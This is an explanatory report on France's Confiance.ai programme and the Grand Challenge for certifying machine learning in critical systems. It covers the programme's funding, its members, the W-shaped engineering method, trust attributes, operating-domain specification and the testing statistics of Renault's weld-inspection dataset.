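# Confiance.ai and France's Grand Challenge on trustworthy AI for critical systems

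## What the Grand Challenge and Confiance.ai were set up to do

Confiance.ai (*confiance* means "trust") was a French research programme on putting machine learning into products whose failure can kill people or cause heavy losses. It had a budget of €45 million and ran from January 2021 to September 2024. Nine large companies, including Airbus, Renault and Thales, worked with four research institutes, and about thirty more laboratories and firms joined during the programme. Confiance.ai was the technological part of a state initiative, the *Grand Défi* or Grand Challenge, which aimed to secure and certify AI-based systems and make them reliable. The other two parts dealt with standards and the evaluation of applications.

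Emmanuelle Escorihuela, who chaired the programme's steering committee, said in the launch press release, *Programme « Confiance.ai »* (2021), that many demonstrators existed and that the hard part was industrialising them for critical uses. The obstacle was getting such products approved, because approval assumes that engineers can explain what they built.

### Why a learned component is hard to certify

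The partners defined a critical system as one whose accidents, breakdowns or errors could have serious consequences for people and property. Most everyday AI falls outside that definition. Julien Chiaroni directed the Grand Challenge from the General Secretariat for Investment, a service of the prime minister. In *Vers la confiance, voire la certification, des systèmes à base d'intelligence artificielle* (2021), he illustrated the difference with an example from a speech by the armed forces minister. A machine that recommends the wrong film only spoils a Sunday evening, while a driverless car that makes the wrong decision can kill its passengers.

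Many critical systems therefore need certification before they enter service. An authorized assessor checks that the product meets specific requirements, with stricter checks where a failure would do more harm. Many of the requirements come from standards, which are published documents that set out what an industry and its regulators accept as good practice.

Suppose a car maker uses a camera to check the welds on a chassis, and requires each seam to be at least four millimetres wide (an invented rule). A conventional program measures the seam and compares it with that threshold. If an auditor asks why the threshold is four, the engineer can point to the requirement. If the auditor asks whether the program respects it, the engineer can point to tests on seams slightly narrower and slightly wider. A neural network is instead trained on thousands of photographs of welds labelled good or bad,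 and an optimisation procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The four-millimetre threshold doesn't appear anywhere in the network, and no single number in it corresponds to a requirement.

François Terrier, a director at the CEA, the French atomic energy commission, makes the same comparison in *No Trust without regulation!* (2023). Engineers can justify any value in a conventional program by the requirement that produced it. They generally cannot do this even for a network's hyper-parameters, the settings that developers choose themselves, such as the number of layers. Terrier says this is because developers keep no usable record linking each value to a requirement, and because nobody has precisely stated the function the network is to perform. Better record-keeping might solve the first problem, but the second is harder, since engineers tend to use machine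 learning for tasks whose function they cannot write down, such as recognizing a sound weld from an image's pixels.

Certification is easier when a system's correct behaviour can be defined mathematically. Terrier's example is ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Early work indicates that it is possible in principle to prove that a network satisfies such a definition, though the number of cases to examine grows very fast. Certification is therefore difficult largely because a specification is missing, and only partly because the network is opaque.

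More testing may not fill the gap because, as Terrier notes, the space of possible inputs is too large to cover, and engineers struggle even to define what covering it would mean. Chiaroni looked to simulation for the necessary volume of tests, but noted that someone must then show that the simulator is good enough for its results to count as evidence.

*The wall of safety for AI* (Braunschweig, Gelin and Terrier, 2022), written from inside the programme, describes a real case of weld inspection supplied by Renault. Renault had chosen a neural network because people without software expertise could train it. The network classified welds very well, but the factory's quality managers still did not trust it. The paper describes the programme's task as building the arguments that would convince them. This is different from raising accuracy and harder to measure, because success depends on what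 a particular authority finds convincing.

An ML component is the part of a system whose behaviour machine learning derives from data. Chiaroni insisted that engineers must judge it together with its data, the electronics it runs on and the setting where people use it. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated range of conditions in which a component is expected to work. For the weld inspector, it might specify the lighting, the camera angle and the types of joint. The ODD partly makes up for the missing specification, because engineers can at least say under what conditions the component must perform even when they cannot say exactly how. Terrier calls it a key to formalising the specifications of AI systems. Braunschweig and colleagues wanted components that raise an alert as they approach the boundary of the ODD and stop once they have left it, which requires a clearly defined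 boundary.

### From the Innovation Council to three pillars

*La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, France's court of auditors, traces the Grand Challenge to the national AI strategy that President Macron announced in March 2018, after a report by the mathematician Cédric Villani. In July 2018, at its first meeting, a new Innovation Council picked two Grand Challenges on AI: one on medical diagnosis, and one on how to secure and certify systems that use AI and make them reliable. The money was to come from an Innovation and Industry Fund that the state had created in January 2018. According to *Research and Investment Platform for the Safety and Security of Autonomous Mobility*, the web page of PRISSMA, a project that later drew on the fund, the state built the fund's €10 billion endowment from sales of its holdings in Engie and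 Renault and from shares in EDF and Thales. The fund was expected to yield €250 million a year, and about €120 million of its resources was meant for Grand Challenges.

In July 2019 eight French industrial groups signed a manifesto on AI for industry. Six of them (Air Liquide, Airbus, Renault, Safran, Thales and Valeo) later became founding members of Confiance.ai. Work still didn't start until two and a half years after the Innovation Council's choice. The partners spent nine months of that time on a common roadmap.

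Chiaroni reduced the challenge to three problems: how to design AI systems safely, how to evaluate them well enough to guarantee that they work, and how to create the standards for eventually certifying them. The challenge had one pillar for each problem. Confiance.ai covered design, including the methods and software tools, and the PRISSMA project covered evaluation. AFNOR, the French standards body, coordinated the third pillar, an effort to bring companies onto the European and international committees that write AI standards.

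### PRISSMA and the evaluation of automated vehicles

PRISSMA addressed evaluation in one sector, automated road transport, in partnership with the ministry for ecological transition. It ran from April 2021 to April 2024. According to PRISSMA's *The project*, the partners focused on driverless shuttles and on small automated robots, which they called droids. France already had a strategy for approving shuttles, which the partners could build on, but they had to devise one for droids.

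They planned to work from the cheapest tests to the most realistic. They would start with simulation, mainly to find the critical scenarios, then use test benches and closed tracks, and finally run trials on real roads. STRMTG, a state technical service that develops safety-demonstration rules for automated road transport, took part in all eight of PRISSMA's work packages and lists other issues the project had to settle. One package dealt with the conditions under which simulation counts as acceptable evidence, which had worried Chiaroni in 2021. Another dealt with the justification file, the evidence beyond testing that a developer would submit for certification. A third covered maintenance, including how to notice that a vehicle's performance has drifted from its requirements after approval.

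PRISSMA's partners carried out trials. Gruyer, Régnier and colleagues describe several proofs of concept for using simulation in the approval of autonomous vehicles. *Homologation tests protocols & strategy*, by Regnier, Piperno and colleagues, sets out protocols for test benches and closed roads. Jonville, Maisonobe and colleagues, in *POC implementation in real conditions*, then applied the evaluation method on open roads with existing prototypes. Such trials can show whether a procedure is workable, but they provide little evidence of how often it would pass an unsafe vehicle, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

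### Members, money and dates

The thirteen founding members of Confiance.ai were nine companies and four research bodies. The companies were Air Liquide (industrial gases), Airbus, Atos and Sopra Steria (both in IT services), Naval Group (warships), Renault, Safran (aircraft engines), Thales (defence and aerospace electronics) and Valeo (car parts). The research bodies were the CEA, the computer science institute Inria, and two technological research institutes, IRT Saint Exupéry and IRT SystemX. *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt* (2020), the call to laboratories of December 2020, still lists the electricity company EDF as a member, but EDF was no longer on the list by the launch event in July 2021.

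The state chose IRT SystemX to coordinate the programme, according to the institute's *Confiance.ai*. SystemX also contributed on the same footing as the other contributors. By March 2024, representatives of member companies chaired the steering committee (Juliette Mattioli of Thales) and the executive committee (Fabien Mangeant of Air Liquide). Teams worked in Toulouse and in Saclay, near Paris.

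The partners announced "more than 300" full-time equivalents. The number makes more sense as a total of person-years over the whole programme, at about €150,000 each. If it meant 300 people in each of the four years, €45 million would come to under €40,000 per person per year, including salaries, overheads and computing.

Sources differ on how much of the €45 million was public money. At the launch, Jean-Baptiste Djebbari, the junior minister for transport, said that the state's Future Investments Programme was financing Confiance.ai with €30 million, which would leave €15 million for the members. But seven months earlier, the call to laboratories had given the same €30 million as state funding for the whole Grand Challenge over four years, with contributions from companies and institutes on top. If so, the €30 million also had to fund PRISSMA and the standards work, and the state's share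 of Confiance.ai was smaller. The public accounts do not settle the question. The Cour des comptes found that both AI challenges lost momentum when their coordinators left, and that the tracking of money and results also suffered. The best available figure for the public share is two-thirds, which rests only on Djebbari's statement.

The membership grew through open calls. The December 2020 call offered laboratories up to 20% of the programme's budget, as contracts for short studies or as doctoral and postdoctoral posts, and eleven laboratories had joined by October 2021. A second call, issued on the day of the launch event, was for start-ups and small companies. Twelve were selected in December 2021 and started the next month, as the partners announced in *Confiance.ai dévoile les 12 start-up et PME innovantes lauréates* (2021). The final size is usually given as "about fifty" partners,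 but *Confiance.ai Day* (2024), a CEA-List press release from the programme's last year, gives 25 industrial and 17 academic partners, 42 in total.

Work began in January 2021, though some accounts date the start to the public launch at a Valeo research centre on 1 July 2021. The partners had announced a four-year programme for 2021 to 2024. The 2024 press release gives the end as both "September 2024" and "late 2024", and the trade publication ActuIA's *Confiance.ai* later confirmed September. The work therefore lasted three years and nine months. The closing white paper, *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (2024), refers to more than four years of collaboration between the partners, which is correct only if the nine months of preparation are included.

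### Seven projects

The partners promised a platform of methods and software tools for designing, validating, qualifying, deploying and maintaining products that use AI. They wanted it to be "sovereign", open, interoperable and durable, and expected it to lower development costs. They also intended it to provide a technical framework for the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed a few months before the launch. They divided the work into seven projects, two of which supported the other five.

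| Project | Task |
|---|---|
| Integration and use cases (support) | Build the common platform and set up the industrial cases on which to judge the tools |
| Processes, methods and tools (support) | Revise classical algorithm, software and system engineering to suit AI |
| Characterisation and qualification | Measure a component's quality and its robustness (whether its output stays right when the input is perturbed within stated limits), assess explanations, and detect abnormal data in operation |
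| Design | Find training and modelling methods that make a component trustworthy by construction |
| Data and knowledge engineering | Annotate, enlarge and check datasets, and evaluate how well they cover the ODD |
| Integration, verification, validation and qualification | Adapt these steps to AI, by level of criticality, as a path towards certification |
| Embedded AI | Keep a component trustworthy within limits of size, weight, energy and computing time |

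The partners based the projects on a list of more than forty scientific and technical challenges, which they kept revising. In the first year they started with the easier material, mainly neural networks for images, time series and tabular data. They left text, audio and systems that combine learning with explicit knowledge for later.

Braunschweig and colleagues write that "trustworthy" could be read as "safe" in the early phases, a narrower meaning than the programme's name suggests. Terrier attributes this emphasis to a division between two communities. People who study the use of AI care most about fairness, transparency and what end users will accept, while engineers who must get a system certified care about reliability, robustness and traceability. For critical systems, the engineers' view comes first. That priority was defensible for a consortium of aircraft, car and defence companies.

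Each tool was to be tested on a use case from a member company. The partners accepted a case only if it concerned a function that already used AI, some authority had objected to that function, the data were accessible, and the person responsible for the product was involved. *"Confiance.ai" programme* (2021) lists the first six cases as understanding road scenes by camera, inspecting welds, forecasting demand for liquid air, interpreting aerial photographs, industrial visual inspection, and collision avoidance for drones.

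The terms were hard to meet in full. Companies hesitated to share data or network designs that gave them a competitive edge. They could offer public data or well-known networks instead, but those seldom came with a record of their development. Without that record, the partners could test a tool on the function but learn little about whether the method around it was sound. Many of the functions were still prototypes, and Braunschweig and colleagues did not expect them to enter critical industrial systems soon. They thought the major challenge would be to connect the safety requirements of a whole system with the technical solution inside one component.

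## The engineering method, step by step

To connect the safety requirements of a whole system with the inside of one component, the partners wrote a single engineering process, the end-to-end method, that runs from the first specification to operation. Engineers of conventional systems already have such processes in their standards and company manuals. Critical systems with a machine-learning component had no detailed step-by-step guide, according to Awadid, Robert and Langlois in *MBSE to Support Engineering of Trustworthy AI-Based Critical Systems* (MBSE is model-based systems engineering, which uses formal models in place of documents). They attributed this to the different cultures of systems engineers and machine-learning engineers, the weak links between them, and the lack of any formal description of what machine-learning engineers do, which was missing partly because the technology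 kept changing.

### From a V to a W

Engineers usually develop a critical system in a V-shaped process. Going down the left side, they specify the whole system, then its subsystems, then each component, and they build the components at the bottom. Going up the right side, they assemble the parts and check each level against the specification on the opposite side. Verification means checking that a part meets its specification, while validation means checking that the specification describes the right thing. Qualification is the formal demonstration that the result is fit for its intended use.

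The partners kept the V for the system and its components. For the model, they replaced it with a W, two Vs side by side. In the left-hand V, engineers specify, train and evaluate the model on development computers. In the right-hand V, they turn the chosen model into software or electronics for the machine that will use it, and test it again there.

The peak in the middle of the W is an extra checkpoint, where engineers evaluate the model as an algorithm before anyone implements it. Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, call this step critical. It also helps engineers find the cause of a failure. If a weld classifier fails at the peak, the cause lies in the data, the model or the requirements. If it passes there but fails the same tests on the factory's hardware, the engineers should first suspect the conversion.

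The W came from aviation. *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*, a Thales white paper from January 2026, cites the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s 2021 guidance on machine learning as its reference for the W.

### What engineers do and hand over

Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022) gave the programme's first account of the stages in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*. Engineers begin by treating the system as a black box and writing down what it must do in operation. From this they derive requirements for the ML component and divide them into data and model requirements. At least one data or model requirement must cover each requirement passed down from the system level.

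Suppose the weld-inspection station must catch gaps in a seam under any lighting found on the line (an invented requirement). The data requirement might call for photographs of gaps under each kind of lighting, and the model requirement might set the largest share of gaps that the classifier may miss. Mattioli and colleagues want numerical performance objectives (with tolerances where they apply), limits on the outputs, and the expected response to perturbed inputs. If the component's engineers add a requirement of their own, they record why and send it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. This matters for certification because a choice made inside the component could otherwise create a hazard that nobody at system level knows about.

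System specification also yields the ODD. Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues complain in *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment* that many teams with an AI prototype skip this step or define the ODD vaguely as whatever their training data cover. An ODD defined that way cannot be used to check the data, since the data would satisfy it by definition.

Data engineers take over the data requirements and the ODD. They list the conditions that must vary across the samples, then collect, clean and label the samples. They hand over three separate datasets: one for training, one for tuning the model (the validation set, which is unrelated to validation in the V cycle) and one for the final test.

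An algorithm engineer then picks a type of model, trains it and adjusts its settings until its accuracy on the validation set is acceptable. Engineers evaluate the trained model by running it on the test set, applying formal verification (a mathematical proof that the model has a property for every input in a given set), or both. Depending on the result, they send the model back for more training or select it for implementation.

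Mattioli and colleagues were least confident about the evaluation stage. They thought a valid demonstration might, in the worst case, need test sets of millions of samples, and that the alternatives, formal verification and simulation, were still at an early stage of research. The usual remedy is to narrow the ODD until the relevant conditions are few enough to test, which leaves the buyer with a component that works in fewer situations.

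Mattioli and colleagues also suggest that both the training data and the network's structure and parameters can count as detailed requirements for the component's behaviour. This would supply the specification that Terrier identified as missing, but mostly as a formality, since an auditor still could not tell from the photographs or the parameters what rule the component follows.

The selected model serves as a detailed design for the software and hardware engineers in the right-hand V. According to Thales, they split the algorithm into pieces if the target hardware requires it, rerun the earlier test data on that hardware, and add their own tests. They also measure the component's memory use, its power consumption and the longest time it can take to answer. Response time matters because a classifier that is right 97% of the time is still no good on a moving production line if some answers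 arrive after the car has left.

The programme's early pipeline, as described in 2022, put implementation before evaluation. Its later method, the W, has an evaluation both before and after implementation, which is the larger practical difference between the two.

The system's engineers then integrate the component, which can force another round of specification, development and testing. After deployment, the operators need a way to monitor, maintain and adapt the model, because the data it receives may change suddenly. The engineers must deliver the product with evidence that it works. IRT Saint Exupéry reports that the partners adopted assurance cases to organise this evidence, which are structured arguments that link each claim about a system to the evidence for it.

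### Standards from above, research from below

The partners based the method's overall structure on drafts of two standards: ISO/IEC 5338, on the life cycle of AI systems, and AS 6983, on machine learning in aviation. Such standards are generic and state that a model needs evaluating without explaining how. For the details, the partners read the documents of the programme's research teams, interviewed the researchers, and picked out methods that were mature enough to include.

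This made it likely that the method would agree with the coming standards. It also meant that the method could be no more complete than the research, so where no team had a mature technique, the method included a step named in the standards but no way to carry it out.

People needed to be able to find their way around the result. An earlier paper, *Engineering Dependable AI Systems* (2022), by Adedjouma, Alix and colleagues, had proposed a model-based framework that started from the needs of the industrial partners. Awadid and colleagues used the modelling tool Capella and its companion method Arcadia, which engineers normally use to design a product. They treated the programme's workbench of software tools, together with the engineers who would use it, as the product.

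Arcadia divides a design into four perspectives, and the partners gave each a new meaning. The operational analysis describes the method itself, meaning the engineers' roles, activities and exchanges. The system analysis lists the services that the workbench must provide for those activities. The logical architecture lists the abstract resources behind the services, and the physical architecture lists the actual software. With all four linked, one could trace any activity in the method to the tool that supports it.

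A notation made only for processes would have been simpler, but it could not also have described the workbench. Capella had its own restrictions, so the programme had a plug-in developed to represent activities and processes as the authors wanted.

### Zooming in on one activity

In the Capella model, a user can open any step of the cycle to see the activities inside it. Awadid and colleagues demonstrate this with three levels. The top level is the whole engineering cycle, which includes the activity "evaluate the trained ML model". The middle level is a part of that activity, "evaluate the robustness of the trained model". Engineers first test the model on perturbed data, and attempt formal verification only if the tests go well, because proofs are resource-intensive. The lowest level breaks the testing phase, "evaluate robustness with sampling and perturbation", into steps that an engineer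 can carry out with particular tools.

Awadid and Robert describe those steps. Before the algorithm engineer can start, the robustness requirement must specify the maximum deviation in the model's behaviour for a given intensity of perturbation. For the weld classifier, the requirement might be that accuracy falls by at most two percentage points when the photographs are 20% darker (all numbers in this example are invented). The engineer then works as follows.

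1. Collect the inputs: the type of problem (classifying images), the type of data (photographs) and the type of perturbation (brightness).
2. Choose a tool from the programme's set that fits those inputs.
3. Darken the test photographs with the tool, run the model on them and record its performance.
4. Compare this with the model's performance on the original photographs.

If the classifier is right on 97% of the original images and 95.5% of the darkened ones, the loss is 1.5 points and the model meets the requirement. If it is right on 94.5% of the darkened images, the loss is slightly too large, and the engineer can reduce the darkening until the loss falls within two points, perhaps at 15% darkening. If accuracy falls to 70%, the engineer stops and reports the result. Alternatively, the engineer can keep reducing the perturbation towards zero regardless of the threshold, which shows more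 fully the range in which the model is robust.

The process doesn't define "slightly" too large, so two engineers could treat the same model differently. In the middle outcome, a model that copes with 15% darkening has still failed a requirement set at 20%. The engineer now knows where the limit lies, but someone must then retrain the model or restrict the lighting conditions in the system specification.

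Partners tried this process and its tools on industrial cases, including weld inspection, demand forecasting and visual inspection. Awadid and Robert write that feedback from the companies improved some tools, but they withhold the detailed results as confidential. Outsiders can therefore judge whether the steps make sense, but not how often the process catches a fragile model.

### Which properties to evaluate

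Robustness is one trust attribute, a property that contributes to trustworthiness and that engineers can assess. The partners needed a list of the others. They used a draft international standard's definition of trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", so the list depends on who the stakeholders are.

An early version, by Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, sorts the attributes into four groups:

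- technology, such as accuracy, robustness, safety and security
- interaction with people, such as usability and interpretability
- ethics, such as fairness, privacy and respect for the law
- "trust intermediaries", meaning audit, quality assurance and certification

Some attributes fit more than one group. Explainability concerns both ethics and interaction, and the authors admit that they placed such cases arbitrarily.

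In their paper on trustworthiness assessment, Awadid and colleagues instead give six main headings: data and knowledge quality, dependability, operability, robustness, explainability, and human control. Fairness and privacy are no longer headings, which fits the priority Terrier described for critical systems.

Each heading is a macro-attribute, the top of a branch in a tree. Engineers cannot assess a macro-attribute directly, so they assess the atomic attributes at the ends of its branches and combine the results. Each atomic attribute must come with something observable, either a metric or an expected proof. Under data quality, for instance, one metric for completeness is the share of items in a dataset that are not missing. Other attributes, such as usability, depend on human judgement, and Mattioli and colleagues ask for a rigorous procedure to manage that subjectivity.

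For a given use, the engineers choose attributes according to the ODD, the field of application, and the people involved and their roles. A safety engineer and a data engineer, for example, may mean different things by "accuracy". Attributes can also conflict, as when a more effective model is harder to explain, so listing more of them doesn't make the choice safer. The selection is a judgement about context, and neither paper treats it as a calculation. The European Trustworthy AI Association, founded in 2025 to maintain the programme's results, now runs open competitions in which the company that supplies the case makes that judgement.

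Mattioli and colleagues are also careful about the word "measure". Strictly, one can measure only a physical property that has a reference quantity of the same kind, and trustworthiness has no unit. Engineers can score each attribute on a scale, but to merge the scores into one number they must also decide which attributes matter most.

### What the partners released in March 2024

On 7 March 2024, the founding members presented the method, along with a catalogue of software components, and opened both to companies and researchers (IRT SystemX, *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods*, 2024). They sorted the components into nine functional sets: end-to-end engineering, data life cycle, model and component life cycle, component evaluation, component deployment, management of the system in operation, robustness, explainability, and uncertainty quantification.

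The public entry point is a website called the body of knowledge. *ML System Engineering Supported by a Body of Knowledge*, by Mattioli, Tachet and colleagues, describes how it was built. The site's creators collected definitions and practices from standards, research projects and scientific papers, and wrote new definitions where those in the literature did not fit. They stored these as a knowledge graph, a network of short statements that each link two concepts, such as "data engineering is an activity of MLOps" (MLOps is the practice of running machine-learning models in production). Data scientists, software engineers and safety specialists reviewed the content.

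A visitor picks an activity on the map of the engineering cycle and gets its text and Capella diagram. For robustness, the site gives the two-phase strategy and the criteria for choosing a tool, including the kind of model, the data, and the type and intensity of the perturbation. Mattioli and colleagues write that following the guidance does not ensure that a system complies with regulation, though it may help a company justify its compliance. This is more credible than their other claim, that the body of knowledge can guarantee that stakeholders' varied requirements are met.

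When Awadid and colleagues presented their paper on the Capella model at a conference in early 2024, they acknowledged that the method did not yet cover every engineering step. They had worked mainly on the operational analysis, one of the model's four perspectives, so they had not yet formally linked activities to tools. The teams had tried each method separately on a use case, but nobody had yet run a succession of activities, with different methods and tools, on the same use case.

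The last gap is the most serious because the method is meant to join the steps together, and tools that work well alone may still fail when used in sequence. For example, a robustness test needs a requirement in exactly the right form, which the engineer who wrote the specification months earlier may not have supplied.

The partners first tried to close that gap on Renault's weld inspection system, which the quality managers distrusted most for critical welds. They applied components for robustness, explainability and monitoring to the same system, and IRT SystemX calls this the first end-to-end evaluation of the method.

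By March 2024, several of the programme's tools had been used on a single case, which Awadid and colleagues had listed as future work. The announcement names three functions, all from the later part of the cycle, evaluation and operation, and gives no results for them. It also does not report that the quality managers, whose distrust was the reason for choosing the case, changed their minds. Renault connected the work with AI@Scale, its own programme for spreading AI through the company.

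Two other trials in the same announcement were narrower. Thales applied the method's trust attributes to a system that detects objects in aerial images, and improved its training data with synthetic images. IRT SystemX describes this work as the initial steps towards industrial deployment. Air Liquide exceeded 98% precision in counting gas bottles by camera in bad weather, after using generative AI to remove raindrops and snowflakes from the images and make night scenes look like daytime. That is a good result for one technique, but it has little bearing on whether the engineering process as a whole works.

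By late 2025, the collection had grown to more than 130 methodological guidelines and 50 tools, which partners had applied to about a dozen industrial cases, according to the European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025). *Stratégies d’industrialisation de l’IA de confiance pour les applications industrielles critiques* (Mangeant, 2025) reports similar totals and thirteen cases. Neither source distinguishes cases where engineers followed the whole method from cases where they tried a single tool.

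### Thales's version of 2026

Thales has since published its own account of the process, a January 2026 white paper that keeps the programme's central pieces. It credits the body of knowledge for its diagram of the W, refers to the programme for trust attributes, and repeats that trustworthiness has no unit of measurement. Engineers still work out the ODD by refining the system's specification and analysing the data.

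The paper calls the left-hand V the algorithm engineering layer and places it between systems engineering and the engineering of software and hardware. Thales presents the layer as new, and it is new relative to ordinary industrial practice, but Juliette Mattioli, the first author, had already described algorithm engineering as a distinct process in the programme's 2022 paper.

The scope has changed more, since the programme's method dealt with machine learning, whereas Thales also covers symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic, and hybrids of the two. Simple rule-based systems need no new process because existing standards have already been used to certify them. For complex reasoning engines, which do need one, Thales models the process on the W, with knowledge bases in place of training data.

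Thales also adds a step before the W begins, which is to decide which functions may use AI. In Thales' *Building Trustworthy AI for Critical Systems*, an article about the paper, co-author Fateh Kaakai gives the example of flight controls in commercial aircraft, which contain no AI. EASA does not currently plan to authorise AI for the most critical functions. Excluding AI from a function perhaps takes less work than any other safety measure in the process, since a function without an ML component needs none of the evidence that later steps require for one.

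Thales also accepts that engineers can use AI to draft requirements or check them, but advises against using it for both on the same project. If the same tool wrote and approved a requirement, one flaw in the tool could affect both stages. The company wants a standard for qualifying such tools, like the one aviation already has for conventional software tools.

The most important change comes after deployment. Engineers have traditionally built confidence in a system before release, but Thales expects them to rely more and more on runtime assurance. This means monitoring the system as it works and triggering a prepared response when something goes wrong, such as switching to a backup or shutting down a function. Runtime assurance is needed because design-time checks have limits that matter more as systems become more autonomous.

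Updates are harder still. Thales gives the example of a model that recognises military targets but starts to miss tanks after the enemy covers them with vegetation overnight. Engineers can retrain the model, but repeating the whole W for every such change would take too long and cost too much. Thales's *Maîtriser l'IA de confiance* (2026), the French edition published in June, calls the reasons obvious. The company wants industry and the certification authorities to develop methods for approving small changes. These would include an explicit trade-off between safety and the mission, and a report of the remaining risk to whoever must accept it, such as a military commander.

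Thales calls this a research priority. Its proposal to sell AI as a continuously updated service depends on the outcome, since each update to a critical system would need some form of approval. Without a lighter procedure, the maker must either repeat the full W cycle at every retraining or keep the old model as operating conditions change.

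## Specifying the operating conditions and building the data

In the programme's method, a vague ODD weakens every later step, from collecting data to monitoring the component in service. Renault's weld inspection is the most detailed example of writing an ODD, because Renault later allowed the partners to publish the task and share the photographs with outside teams.

### What the weld inspector must do

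A car chassis has many weld seams in different positions. A human operator inspects them all today, because the safety of the car's users gives the check a legal weight. According to the European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection* (the Foundation appears to be the association under an earlier name), the aim is to send the operator fewer photographs. The component looks at a photograph of each weld and returns one of three answers:

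- OK, if the weld is normal
- KO, if it has a defect, ideally with the defect's place in the image, so that the operator finds it faster
- UNKNOWN, if the component cannot classify the photograph with confidence

The operator reviews every KO and every UNKNOWN. A good weld marked KO takes a little of the operator's time, while a defective weld marked OK goes on to the next stage without review. The specification says that a photograph of a defective weld must never be marked OK, but further down it says that engineers need only minimise such errors. A component can guarantee that there are none only by never answering OK, and then it saves no work. Minimising them is achievable, but an auditor cannot check it without a maximum miss rate, which the specification doesn't give. It adds only that a miss is more serious on some seams than on others.

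The ODD sets four conditions for the photographs:

- brightness between 60 and 140 "lumens"
- blur, caused by the vibration of the line, at a variable level
- a seam rotated by no more than 10° either way
- a piece shifted by up to 5 millimetres, or about 100 pixels, depending on the seam and the camera

For any photograph outside these limits, the component must answer UNKNOWN.

A limit is testable if someone can measure the condition in a given photograph. Brightness nearly meets this test because the dataset includes a brightness value computed from each image. However, the ODD gives the limits in lumens, which measure the light a lamp gives off, so they are probably values on the image's own scale with the wrong unit attached. Blur can't be tested because the ODD sets no maximum, although software gives each photograph a blur score. Rotation has clear limits, but the dataset gives angles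 only for synthetic images, which engineers make by transforming real ones. They would have to estimate the angle of a real photograph themselves. Position is easier to test because nine in ten photographs come with the coordinates of a box around the weld.

Even the clear limits differ between documents. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, cites the programme's weld ODD as a simple example to follow, and gives the rotation limits as 30° either way. The partners may have narrowed the range, or someone may have miscopied it. A photograph tilted by 20° is a fair test of the classifier under the 30° limits, but under the narrower limits the only correct answer is UNKNOWN.

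An ODD can also omit a condition. Renault's list, for example, does not cover a dirty lens, oil on the metal or a new grade of steel. A component could satisfy all four conditions in testing and still receive photographs its engineers never planned for.

### From limits to requirements on the data

An ODD describes the conditions around a system, but the component receives only images. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for translating those conditions into image properties, following the draft aviation standard that the programme also drew on. Engineers first translate each condition into measurable properties and justify the translation. If a landing system must work in mist, for example, they set ranges of contrast and brightness that cover misty images. They then specify how the values should be spread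 within each range, which can depend on the place, since Toulouse and Montreal have different weather. If there are too many parameters to handle, they look for ones that depend on each other and reduce the list.

They then write data quality requirements. Cappi and colleagues use four, and each has an obvious counterpart for the weld inspector.

| Requirement | What it asks | For the weld inspector |
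|---|---|---|
| Source suitability | Data from a source that fits the purpose | Photographs from the line's own cameras, or evidence that others are close enough |
| Completeness | Coverage of the whole ODD | Good and defective welds on every seam, across the range of light, angle and position |
| Representativeness | The full range of each parameter, in the specified distribution | Dim photographs in the proportion that the line produces |
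| Accuracy | Correct labels | KO on every defective weld and on no other |

*Completeness* and *representativeness* can conflict when something important is rare. The *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021), an earlier set of recommendations, recommends that every operating situation appear often enough (completeness) and that the evaluation data show operating conditions in the proportions expected in service (representativeness). An engineer who follows the second rule on a good production line will collect very few bad welds.

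### What 1.4% does to training and testing

Renault's dataset has about 114,000 photographs of twelve types of weld seam. About 1,600 of them (1.4%) show defects, or one for every 70 that show good welds. The published totals are 114,231 and 114,321, while the counts by image resolution add up to 114,730.

The imbalance first affects training, which adjusts a network to reduce its average error. A network that answers OK every time is already right on 98.6% of the photographs, so without correction it gains little by learning what a defect looks like. Engineers can counter this by showing it the defective photographs more often or by penalising missed defects more heavily. They can also make variants, and the dataset's format has fields for synthetic images produced by blurring, brightening, rotating or shifting a real photograph. These help the network recognise a known crack in poor light,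 but they don't contain any new kinds of crack.

In testing, the imbalance makes overall accuracy almost meaningless. Engineers need to know the share of defects the component misses, which they can estimate only from photographs of defective welds. If they hold back a fifth of the dataset as a test set, it will contain about 320 defects. A component with a true miss rate of 0.9% would still catch them all about one time in twenty. The evidence is weaker for a single seam. If the defects were spread evenly over the twelve types, each would have about 27 in the test set, and a component that misses one defect in ten would catch all 27 about as often. Renault treats some seams as more critical than others, so the result for each seam matters.

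In 2025 the partners ran an open competition on this task, the *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, using a smaller set of 22,851 photographs of three seams, with 500 defects. Even if the organisers had kept all 500 for the test, a perfect score would have been compatible with a true miss rate of 0.6%.

To support a claim that the component misses fewer than one defect in 10,000, engineers would need to see it catch about 30,000 defects in a row. If 1.4% of welds are defective, the line would have to photograph more than two million welds to supply them. Mattioli and colleagues had feared test sets of that size. The UNKNOWN answer is useful because engineers who lack this evidence can make the component more cautious and have the operator check more welds.

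### Labels, and the tools for checking them

Experts and operators labelled the welds, but *Dataset Description*, the competition's guide to the data, defines the label as the real state of the weld. That is optimistic, because one of Renault's reasons for automating the inspection is that human error makes the results inconsistent. Engineers therefore judge the component partly against labels from the process it is meant to improve.

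Because the dataset has so few defects, even a few labelling errors matter. If labellers had missed 5% of the defects (a hypothetical rate), about 80 defective welds would be labelled as good. Training would push the network to accept those welds, and tests would count a correct detection of one as a false alarm. The dataset keeps expert and operator labels in separate folders, so engineers can compare a component's results on each or test it on expert labels alone.

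The programme's main tools for finding and repairing such problems were DebiAI and Pixano. Both are open source, and IRT SystemX's *Designing trustworthy AI-based systems* presents them as a pair. Engineers use DebiAI, which IRT SystemX developed, to examine whole datasets. They load each item's characteristics and their models' answers, search for biases and outliers, and compare the models. For example, if most of the defects on one seam dated from a week when a lamp was failing, a plot of brightness against label would show the engineers that their network may have learned to recognise dim photographs.

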